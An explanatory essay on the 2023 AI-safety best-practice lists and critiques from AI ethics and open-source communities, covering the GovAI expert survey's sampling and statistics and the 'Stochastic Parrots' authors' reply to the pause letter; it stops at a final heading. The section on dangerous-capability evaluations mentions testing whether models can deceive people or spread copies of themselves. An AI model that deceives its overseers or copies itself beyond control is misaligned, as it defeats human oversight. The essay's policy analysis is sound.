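# Critiques of the 2023 AI catastrophic-risk best-practice lists from the AI ethics and open-source communities

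## The 2023 safety lists and the people who objected to them

In 2023 researchers, companies and governments drew up lists of practices for organisations building the most capable AI models, aiming to keep those models from causing very large harms. Three lists were central to that effort. In May *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported a survey of experts by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. In July seven American companies made the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In October the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which gave guidance to companies. Frontier AI here means general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that match or exceed the most capable models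 of their time.

Testing for dangerous capabilities is central to all three lists. Two groups of critics objected to this approach to safety. AI ethics researchers, trade unions and rights groups argued that it put speculative disasters ahead of harms that AI systems were already causing. Open-source AI developers feared for their freedom to publish models. But both groups mostly wrote about other events that year, so the timeline matters.

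### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

The public argument grew quickly in March, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check compliance. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm caused by AI. The pause never happened, but people spent the rest of the year trying to write audited protocols much like those the signatories had requested.

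The letter's footnotes cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter dwelt on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored what companies were already doing to people.

GovAI ran its survey between 26 April and 8 May. The 51 experts who responded agreed, on average, with all 50 statements about what labs should do. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, but Meta's leaders did not.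 The statement gives developers no advice on what to do. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already causing. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias.

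The White House commitments followed in July. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, when the White House published *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

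The companies made eight commitments. The two on safety are to have people inside and outside each company attack its models to find dangers, and to share what they learn about risks with one another and with governments. The two on security are to protect unreleased models from hackers and disloyal staff, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The four on trust are to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what each model can and cannot do, prioritize research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

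Nearly all of the critics' later arguments relate to two features of the White House text, its treatment of bias and its limited scope. The text lists bias and discrimination among five subjects that red-teamers should give significant attention to, and mentions them again in the commitments on reporting and research. But where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model already released, so the commitments to test and report did not cover any product then on the market. Claims Journal (2023) also noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

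Also in July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, went beyond voluntary promises and proposed legal rules, with government licences for frontier models as one option. The UK government published its guidance, a voluntary "menu" for a very small number of companies, on 27 October, five days before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 30 October more than 100 civil society organisations, experts and campaigners told the prime minister that the summit was a missed opportunity.

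At the summit on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and gave developers a particular responsibility for testing them. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that on the second day a smaller group of governments and companies backed testing before and after release, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do some of it.

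### Testing as the hinge

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers already tested their models for accuracy, toxic language and gender or racial bias. The newer idea was to base decisions about a model's future on the results.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest account of how this would work. It came out in the same month as the GovAI survey, and its authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and GovAI. They proposed testing whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, deceiving people, helping someone acquire weapons or spreading copies of itself, and whether it tends to use them harmfully. "Extreme" harm meant something like tens of thousands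 of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Testing starts before a large training run, when the developer examines smaller and earlier models for warning signs and tries to forecast what the next one will be able to do. The developer repeats the tests at intervals during the run. A worrying result is grounds to pause, find the cause, and then change the training method or settle for a weaker model. After training, the developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards, how heavily to guard it against theft, and what to tell outsiders. As a rule of thumb for hard cases, Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it does not behave as intended.

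The lists adopt this scheme to different degrees. Experts in the GovAI survey agreed that labs should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The UK government suggested that companies set "risk thresholds" in advance, specify the protections each threshold requires, and prepare to stop if a model crosses one before the protections are ready. The White House text is looser, since the companies promised to test and publish but did not promise to hold back a model because of test results.

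Evaluations are usually paired with red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and look for ways to misuse a system or make it fail. An evaluation can be a fixed set of questions that anyone can repeat and score, but red teaming depends more on the testers' ingenuity. For that reason, all three lists recommend that some testers come from outside the company.

Open-source developers have the most at stake in the choice of how to release a model. With access through an application programming interface (API), customers use the model on the developer's servers. The developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can watch for abuse or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and modify it. "Open source" in the full sense also requires the code and information about the training data, although many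 people, including Anderljung and colleagues, use the term for any model that is free to download.

A developer cannot recall an open model, and users can strip out its safeguards, so the UK government gave open-sourcing as its example of "irreversible deployment". It also acknowledged that open models greatly benefit researchers, including safety researchers. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues printed the full set of survey statements in *New Survey* that June. The statements include one that labs should not open-source powerful models unless they can demonstrate that doing so is safe enough, and another that labs should strongly consider releasing such models only through an API.

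The stakes have risen since 2023. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute, which Britain launched at Bletchley under an earlier name, reports that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that is right, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will probably be free to download within a year, unless someone decides to prevent it. The scheme in the lists is also still in use. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests models, covers twelve companies, most of which set capability thresholds and compare their test results with them.

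Shevlane and colleagues explicitly excluded "structural" risks, which depend on how a system interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals little about them. They also excluded harm from models that do an important job badly, because they thought existing tests suited that problem better. These limits are sensible for a paper about one technique, but they leave out much of what AI ethics researchers study. Once the technique became central to what governments and companies called safety, the excluded harms began to seem like they weren't safety problems.

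### Two communities of critics

*Whose Safety?* (2026) defines AI ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody answers for. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. They write that safety researchers tend to attribute a failure to a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers see a social system reproducing old inequities and ask whose interests the goal served in the first place. The civil society groups gave concrete cases in their 2023 open letter to the prime minister, which Cantwell-Corn (2023) quotes at length in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The letter mentions workers fired by algorithm, applicants profiled for loans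 by postcode, and predictive policing, none of which requires a frontier model.

The meaning of "safety" is also disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if safety means only preventing catastrophe, experts on present harms are left out of political deliberation about it, and work on today's systems has to be justified by its use against future disasters. The UK government defined safety broadly, as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", in a document otherwise devoted to frontier AI. By 2026, according to *Whose Safety?*, the narrow sense had become dominant in developers' own safety frameworks.

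Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by keyword and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score about 3,500 papers on how much each engages with the other side, and 95.4% hardly did so at all. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational, and a larger share of those came from ethics than from safety. So the typical researcher in either field ignores the other, and only a small minority took part in the fight of 2023. However, the count of confrontational papers leaves out open letters, interviews and tweets, where most of the fighting took place.

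The open-source community consists of people and organizations that build on freely available models or publish their own: volunteer collectives such as EleutherAI, foundations such as Mozilla, and companies such as Hugging Face, Mistral and the much larger Meta. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* makes their case that public access lets outsiders find faults, helps regulators monitor large systems and makes it easier for newcomers to enter the field. The signatories concede that people can abuse open models, but say the same is true of proprietary ones.

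The two communities overlap a good deal. Deborah Raji, Joy Buolamwini and Abeba Birhane, all known for work on discriminatory AI, signed the openness statement alongside Yann LeCun of Meta and a representative of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Mozilla also signed the letter to the prime minister. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", worked at Hugging Face. These people share a distrust of letting a few companies hold the technology and vouch for its safety themselves. There was some overlap with the other side of the debate too. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, signed both the openness statement and the extinction statement.

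The two communities disagree about what the law should require. Gebru and colleagues want developers to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products generate. An open project can meet the first demand more easily than a secretive company can. The second is much harder for someone who has given a model away and cannot see how people use it. Publishing the weights also does not help an artist whose work was used as training data without consent. Open developers tend to worry about regulation itself. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in any regulation of the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

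### The four charges and their targets

Taken together, the objections come to four charges:

- The lists put speculative catastrophes ahead of discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and other harms that AI is already causing.
- The largest AI companies helped to shape the rules and stand to gain from them, because they can bear costs that smaller rivals cannot.
- By treating the release of model weights as a danger, the lists invite governments to restrict open models, and with them independent research and competition.
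- The lists omit whole topics, such as the workers who filter AI outputs, the use of creative work without consent, and energy consumption.

Many of the best-known texts behind these charges were not about the lists. Gebru and colleagues were answering the pause letter, weeks before GovAI sent out its survey. Bender's remark about monsters concerned the extinction statement. The civil society groups were complaining about a summit's agenda and guest list. These criticisms apply to the lists only by extension, some better than others. Gebru and colleagues could fairly say that the pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms they named, but the same charge against the White House commitments or the UK guidance would need qualification, since both call for tests for bias and discrimination. A complaint about proportion and scope does still apply, because bias is one item among several on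 lists written for models more advanced than the systems that were then sorting job applicants and borrowers.

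## Who was asked in the survey of 51 experts, and what they agreed on

The critics' charges are easiest to check against the GovAI survey, because it is the only one of the three 2023 lists with published data behind it. Schuett and colleagues printed a count of every answer to every statement and named most of the respondents. In their simple model of how rules develop, companies try out practices, some of these become accepted as best practice, standards bodies write them up, and legislators eventually turn the standards into law. They wanted the survey to help with the second step, and suggested that regulators in the US, the EU and the UK could draw on it too. If rules do develop this way, whoever picks the experts has some influence over the law.

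### Fifty statements in eleven minutes

The statements all describe what "AGI labs" should do. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The labs are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have said they want to build AGI, plus companies such as Microsoft and Meta that do similar research.

Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite in four steps. They picked sectors (labs, academia, civil society and a leftover group that included government), then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise by people's publications and jobs, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 (55%) replied, which is a high rate for a survey of AI researchers. But the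 sample was purposive, meaning that they picked people for their knowledge instead of at random. The survey's percentages therefore describe these 51 people and don't provide an estimate, with a known margin of error, of what experts in general think.

The statements came from what individual labs already did or said they planned to do, proposals in the literature, and conversations with colleagues. Respondents rated each one from "strongly disagree" (-2) to "strongly agree" (+2), or answered "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory and twenty were optional, with 36 to 39 people answering each optional one. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or between 13 and 22 seconds per statement, depending on how many optional ones they answered.

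Fifty of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed that labs should assess risks before deploying a powerful model, evaluate it for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people can use it, and bring in external red teams. Across all statements, an average of 85.2% of respondents agreed and 4.6% disagreed. On dangerous-capability evaluations, 44 people agreed strongly, six agreed somewhat, one did not know, and nobody disagreed.

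The only statement that failed to win a majority was that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models. Of the 38 people who answered it, 16 agreed. The other four low-ranked statements were that labs should avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing ones, let researchers from rival labs scrutinise models before deployment, notify people whom a model will harm, and notify the state. Four of these five statements would require a lab to give outsiders information or access.

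On GovAI's blog, Schuett and colleagues described this as "overwhelming support" from "leading experts". Support was overwhelming among the people who answered, but whether they were the leading experts depends on which expertise one considers relevant.

### The people who answered

Twenty-five of the 51 respondents (49%) worked at AGI labs. They made up just over half of those who were willing to say where they worked. The paper gives the labs' share as 43.9%, which is slightly misleading because it is a share of the 57 answers people gave when they could name more than one sector.

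Thirty-three of the 51 respondents agreed to be named. Eleven of them listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one listed Anthropic, and one, Irene Solaiman, listed Hugging Face. None listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta, though some of the 18 anonymous respondents presumably worked at those companies. The named respondents also include two people from Open Philanthropy (then a large funder of AI safety work), several from research centres on catastrophic risk in Oxford, Cambridge and London, and one from GovAI itself. None of the four best-known "Stochastic Parrots" authors is among them, and nobody named listed a trade union or a civil rights group.

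Some of the named respondents had helped to invent the practices they were rating. Toby Shevlane was lead author on *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which proposed dangerous-capability evaluations. Joslyn Barnhart co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with Markus Anderljung, who also co-wrote the survey. Including them was not improper, since anyone who wanted informed opinions on such evaluations in the spring of 2023 would have had to ask Shevlane. But it makes the 98% less surprising, because people who propose a practice tend to favour it.

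Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their list of invitees was "likely biased towards experts that were known to the author team". They add that the list leaned strongly towards people with a track record in AGI safety and governance, and that the most interested people may have been the most likely to reply. They recommend that future surveys include people from safety engineering, science and technology studies, human-computer interaction, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

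They also argue that the field is small and that their 92 invitees included a large share of its leading figures. That answers the worry about sample size reasonably well, but it does little to answer critics who object to the choice of field. A leading expert on discriminatory lending software or the working conditions of data labellers could still not count as an expert in AGI safety and governance. Because researchers in AI safety and AI ethics rarely work together, a list that starts from the authors' own acquaintances would probably miss most such people, even if unintentionally.

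### Lab staff against everyone else

Half the sample worked for the companies in question, so readers may suspect that the companies produced the consensus. This can be checked directly because Schuett and colleagues published separate average scores for lab staff and for 22 other respondents, evenly divided between academia and civil society. The remaining four respondents either did not give a sector or fell into a group too small to analyse.

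| Labs should... | Lab staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| commission third-party audits of models | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| strongly consider releasing powerful models only through an API | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| register large training runs with the state | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| notify the state before deploying powerful models | 0.55 | 1.23 |
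| give independent researchers API access to deployed models | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| let researchers from other labs scrutinise models before deployment | 1.22 | 0.25 |

The first two rows show that the labs did not create the consensus on testing. Without the 25 people who said they worked at labs, the remaining 26 respondents (the 22 in the table plus the other four) give dangerous-capability evaluations an average of about 1.85 out of a possible 2, and outside audits about 1.81. Their average is above zero for all 50 statements, so the labs did not create the wider consensus either.

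In the middle rows, lab staff were less supportive of pausing, registering training runs and telling governments about a model before deploying it. They were more supportive of scrutiny by researchers, including those at competing labs. They still tended to agree with all of these statements, and their average of 1.36 for pausing lies between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". But the other group was nearly unanimous on pausing, with an average of 1.91 among 22 people, which is only possible if none of them disagreed. Lab employees' weaker support for government involvement may bear on regulatory capture, which is best judged alongside the proposals for licensing.

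Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between sectors on any single statement, but this does not show that the sectors agreed. They compared the groups' answers to each statement with a chi-squared test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference. Fifty such tests at the usual 5% level would be expected to produce two or three false positives, so they applied a Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires the strongest of fifty results to reach the 0.1% level. That is hard to do with groups of about two dozen. Going by the standard errors in the tables, the gap on pausing is about 2.5 times its standard error, and the gap on notifying the state about 2.2 times. Either might pass a 5% test if it were the only comparison, but neither is close to 0.1%. The gap on API-only release is about 1.4 times its standard error and could well be noise.

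So the survey was too small to establish differences of this size or to rule them out. The authors also warn that at this sample size significance tests "can be capricious". The gap on pausing is probably worth taking seriously because it is large and in the direction one would expect from the companies' commercial interests, but a larger survey might not reproduce it.

The paper reports one significant difference between sectors. Lab staff agreed more overall, with an average of 1.54, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. The paper interprets this as a sign that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. The result looks fragile, because averaging the fifty scores in the paper's tables gives 1.42 for lab staff and 1.39 for everyone else. The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that a few people named two sectors, since the text lists 13 academics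 and the table of sector averages lists 11. The significance test also pooled all the ratings, so a respondent who answered everything counted fifty times. Moving one or two people who often disagreed from one group to another could therefore change the result a lot.

### The statement on open-sourcing

The most important item for open-source developers was number 37, that labs should keep powerful models closed unless they can show that open-sourcing them is "sufficiently safe". Of the 51 respondents, 43 agreed (29 strongly, 14 somewhat), seven disagreed (one strongly, six somewhat) and one was neutral.

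Seven is a small minority, but no statement had more opponents by head count. One other statement, on treating major updates like new models, also had seven, and two of the optional statements had slightly higher percentages against because fewer people answered them. Seven is also a striking number for a sample with so few open-source developers, and a sample with a substantial number of them would presumably have produced many more objectors.

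Lab staff averaged 1.24 on this statement and everyone else averaged 1.32, so the doubters were probably spread across both groups, and company loyalty does not explain the disagreement.

The statement is titled "No open-sourcing" in the appendix but "no unsafe open-sourcing" everywhere else in the paper. A footnote explains that Schuett and colleagues changed the title "to avoid misconceptions". The new title is closer to the text, which is a conditional rule and not a ban. But they did not define "powerful" or "sufficiently safe", or say who would judge whether a developer had demonstrated safety. Someone who thinks every open model released so far is plainly safe enough could therefore agree strongly, and so could someone who thinks no developer will ever be able to prove it. Both would still be agreeing that the developer has to show safety before release, instead of a critic having to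 show danger, and open-source advocates have mostly resisted putting that burden on developers.

Of the 51 experts, 39 agreed with the companion statement on releasing models through an API, four disagreed, four were neutral and four did not know. The statement says only that labs should "strongly consider" this kind of release, which is softer than the wording in the rest of the survey. Schuett and colleagues regretted the inconsistency and thought that a plain "should" might have reduced agreement further. They suspected that both statements got less support than others because the right way to release a model depends on circumstances that a single sentence cannot cover. The survey's evidence for closing off open models is therefore a large majority for a rule whose key terms were undefined, among people who mostly did not publish open models professionally.

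### Agreement in principle

The most careful outside criticism came in 2025, when The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two anonymous reviewers to assess the paper. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both rated it highly and thought it valuable for policy, which makes their reservations more telling. They also disclose that the second review involved a minor conflict of interest.

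According to the summary in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the first reviewer thought that safety-minded people might be over-represented and pointed out that over 40% of respondents came from labs (an understatement, since the reviewer was relying on the 43.9% figure). The reviewer also argued that the statements capture agreement in principle and never make respondents face a trade-off, such as whether they would still support red teaming and outside audits if these significantly delayed a product.

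Schuett and colleagues anticipated this objection. They suspected that abstract wording had raised the level of agreement, and called the result "a feature, not a bug". They wanted to find out first which practices have broad support and work out the details later. That is a sensible way to start a negotiation, and they say that the "why", "how" and "when" were still open. They had not specified whether labs should adopt the practices now or only as they approach AGI.

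People disagree about the details, as the survey shows on a small scale. The statement that labs should put "appropriate" safety restrictions on powerful models scored 1.80, while statements naming particular restrictions scored lower, with 1.33 for releasing models in stages and 1.19 for API-only release. Agreement about pausing can also hide disagreement about when to pause. A lab employee who believes that no model will be "sufficiently dangerous" for twenty years can agree strongly that labs should pause for such a model without expecting their employer to pause any time soon. The 98% figures are therefore good evidence that hardly anyone in the sample objected to the idea of testing, but poor evidence that they would have accepted any particular test, threshold or delay.

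The second reviewer was more concerned about the statements than about who was surveyed. The authors took some of the statements from what labs already did or planned to do, so the labs' approval may not be surprising. The reviewer wanted explicit criteria for which practices got onto the list.

This criticism fits the top of the ranking well. Schuett and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already working on dangerous-capability evaluations and doing red teaming, and that OpenAI had announced plans for outside audits. The criticism fits the middle less well. As far as the researchers could tell from public information, no lab then had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team. Lab staff nonetheless scored the risk officer (1.53 against 1.25) and the risk committee (1.61 against 1.08) higher than other respondents did, though they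 were less keen on internal audit. So they were not simply endorsing their employers' existing practices. A more lasting problem is that the list left things out. Respondents suggested 50 further practices, including disclosure of labour conditions and environmental impact.

One reviewer also thought the paper overreached in concluding that labs "need to improve their risk management practices", and could not see how that followed from the results. The conclusion does follow, but only if the labs lacked the structures that respondents wanted. The authors' reading of public documents suggests that the labs did lack them, but the survey cannot establish whether those documents accurately reflected what went on inside the companies.

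The Unjournal's evaluation manager concluded that somebody should run a similar survey with more careful sampling and question design. Two years after publication, the manager still thought the 51-expert survey was the most prominent work on its subject.

### One field in three sectors

Comparing lab staff with the other respondents can show whether company employees skewed the result, but not whether the whole field did, because the other respondents came from the same field. Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) studied how that field works.

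Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good), longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) and the study of existential risk. They examine four activities that sustain the community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and studies the community's papers after work. By then, the student's ideas about what is risky and who knows about risk come from more or less the same people. The study appeared in a 2024 special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power,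 which Hendrix (2024) introduced to a wider audience in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

They argue that members of this community have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which is the point most relevant to the survey. Schuett and colleagues reported agreement across labs, academia and civil society, but that agreement counts for less if the three groups got their views from one another rather than independently. The printed names make this plausible, since a DeepMind researcher, a Cambridge fellow working on existential risk and a programme officer at Open Philanthropy belong to three sectors but could easily have read the same work.

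This argument has limits, because a shared background does not make a belief false. Every specialised field trains its own members and decides who is good, and nobody dismisses nuclear engineers' views on reactors because they all went to similar conferences. The analogy is weak, though, because engineers can point to decades of reactors that did or did not fail, and in 2023 the experts on catastrophic AI risk had no comparable record. When there is little evidence to check judgments against, it matters more how people came to hold them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a milder version of the same complaint, that by building an intellectual world outside academia the field escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

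Ahmed and colleagues did not study the GovAI survey, and their work does not show that a different panel would have rejected dangerous-capability testing.

### Two broader panels

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came closest to doing so. They thought the 2023 survey focused too much on AGI and that its tick-box format hid people's reasons. In August 2024 they approached 303 experts and got 76 complete responses. About six respondents worked in industry. Around 14 specialised in discrimination and bias, and others in democratic processes, critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

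The questions were also more specific. Respondents judged whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four risks, including harmful bias and discrimination. They could add comments, and they had to choose the ten measures they thought would work best together, which at least forced them to leave some out.

Much the same practices were rated highest. Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% of respondents thought third-party pre-deployment audits would be effective. The range was 70% to 86% for pre-deployment risk assessments, which in this survey included dangerous-capability evaluations, and 70% to 91% for reporting safety incidents. Almost two-thirds of respondents put third-party audits among their ten. These figures are well below 98%, as one would expect when respondents judge whether a practice works and not just whether companies should do it. But the panel still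 supported the core of the 2023 list, even though it contained few company employees and a fair number of people who study present harms.

Respondents' comments were more critical than their numerical responses. Some doubted that outside audits would be good at finding bias or slowly developing harms. Others thought that emergency drills suited sudden dangers but would do little about discrimination or damage to democracy. Respondents tended to trust measures more when somebody independent was involved, and they worried that companies assessing their own models would lean towards release. These comments give some support to the ethics critics' view that measures designed for acute catastrophes do not automatically work for other harms.

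This was not a fully independent check. Noemi Dreksler of GovAI co-wrote both surveys, and Risto Uuk, the lead author, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. AI safety specialists were still the largest group, at 38%. The percentages pool everyone's answers, so a biosecurity expert's opinion on discrimination counted as much as that of someone who studies it. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. They concede that this may have made the measures look better than they would be in practice. They also concede that they approached no experts on labour markets, education or the creative industries.

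The largest panel so far considered dangers instead of remedies. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, see everyone else's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel completed three rounds between September and November 2025. Recruitment again relied on professional networks and referrals, but people could also nominate themselves through a public form, so they didn't need to know the authors to get onto the panel.

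The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause by 2030. Dangerous capabilities tied for first, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from this source at 21.5% if governments and companies carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or equivalent damage to rights or democracy. So people beyond the 51 GovAI surveyed share the belief behind the 2023 lists that what models can do is a leading source of danger.

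These probabilities deserve some scepticism. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, that each expert rated only the risks in their own specialty, and that specialists tend to give higher odds of disaster than proven forecasters do. About four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which measures would work, so the results cannot show that testing would.

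There was also much less agreement about priorities than the 2023 survey might suggest. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full set of 24 risks, no more than 27% picked any one risk. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%, slightly behind the concentration of power, at 23.5%. Their severity ratings were almost equal, at 3.49 and 3.47. Dangerous-capability evaluations cannot measure the market forces that concentrate power. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on individual models cannot fix those forces, and that the remedies lie in competition policy, labour protections and governance.

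## The "Stochastic Parrots" authors' reply to the pause letter

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the pause letter ignored three harms, including the concentration of power. Saeri and colleagues' panel ranked that harm among its chief worries two and a half years later. The four researchers also had a personal reason to respond, because the letter used their paper "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence for the dangers of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", although the paper warned against talking about language models as if they were people. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

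### The argument in the statement

Gebru and colleagues started from harms that were already happening. Companies exploited workers and took people's data to make products that enriched a few firms. The spread of synthetic text and images reproduced old forms of oppression and made information less reliable. A small number of people were gaining power, which increased inequality. Later that year, in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public discussion with the philosopher Émile Torres, Gebru cited the Kenyan workers who had filtered ChatGPT's outputs as an example of the labour problem. One of them said that five months of this work left him in such a mental state that he lost his entire family.

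Gebru and colleagues attributed these harms to the decisions of people and companies, such as what data to take, how much to pay the workers and where to sell the product. They thought the pause letter hid this by treating ever-larger models as inevitable, so that people could only choose how fast to build them and then adapt. In their view, the race was a set of decisions that companies made for profit and that regulation could change.

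This is why they objected so strongly to the phrase "powerful digital minds". People who believe there is a mind behind a chatbot trust its output too readily. They may also blame the machine when something goes wrong, although "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". Gebru later told TIME that the image of a sentient machine with no humans involved was part of an effort to hide what was going on.

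Gebru and colleagues wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models, tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted to end exploitative labour practices and give a say to the people whom AI affects most, such as immigrants who face automated border controls, gig workers, and artists whose work companies take. They agreed with the signatories that unelected tech leaders should not decide the future of AI, but they did not want academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley to decide it either.

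The "Stochastic Parrots" authors also acknowledged that they and the signatories both wanted watermarks and records of origin to help people recognise synthetic media, which they had themselves proposed in 2021. The overlap was somewhat wider than they suggested. The Future of Life Institute's letter also called for liability for harm caused by AI, and for work on making existing systems more accurate and transparent. It raised the prospect of machines flooding "our information channels with propaganda and untruth", which is close to the second harm on the critics' list. The complaint that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is therefore a little too strong for synthetic media, though it is fair for labour and data, since the letter contains nothing about the people who clean up a model's outputs or the people whose work goes into its training.

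The Future of Life Institute replied to its critics in general on the same day. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) accepted that not all signatories agreed with everything and argued that AI was moving too fast to wait for full consensus. Its later letters moved closer to the critics' views. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign group, in calling for US policies against both current and future harms. A declaration from March 2026 warns against concentrating power in unaccountable institutions, a concern close to Gebru and colleagues' own.

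### What applies to the lists

Because the three lists ask companies for specific practices, the statement applies to them unevenly. The objection to "digital minds" is mostly irrelevant to them. A tester can check whether a chatbot could help a novice make a weapon without assuming anything about minds, because the novice would be the one doing the harm. A company can also hire outside auditors without believing that its model will ever want anything. The objection applies more to some of the tests that Shevlane and colleagues proposed, such as whether a model tends to deceive people, because they treat the model as the one acting. But even there the developer must run the test and deal with the result.

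The lists follow the point about accountability in one sense, since they assign every practice to a company. But all three are voluntary, and none sets a penalty for breaking a promise. Gebru and colleagues wanted builders to be legally accountable for outputs, which is a much stronger demand than asking them to test and report.

Transparency also means different things in the reply and in the companies' commitments to the White House. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their novel, or how much its data labellers earned, would learn little from the capability reports the companies promised.

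Of the reply's points, the demand that people affected by AI have a say applies most strongly to the best-practice lists. A survey like GovAI's, whose respondents mostly already worked on AGI safety, can show whether specialists agree on testing, but not whether the people harmed by AI would have put testing first.

### *Nature* and the charge of ideology

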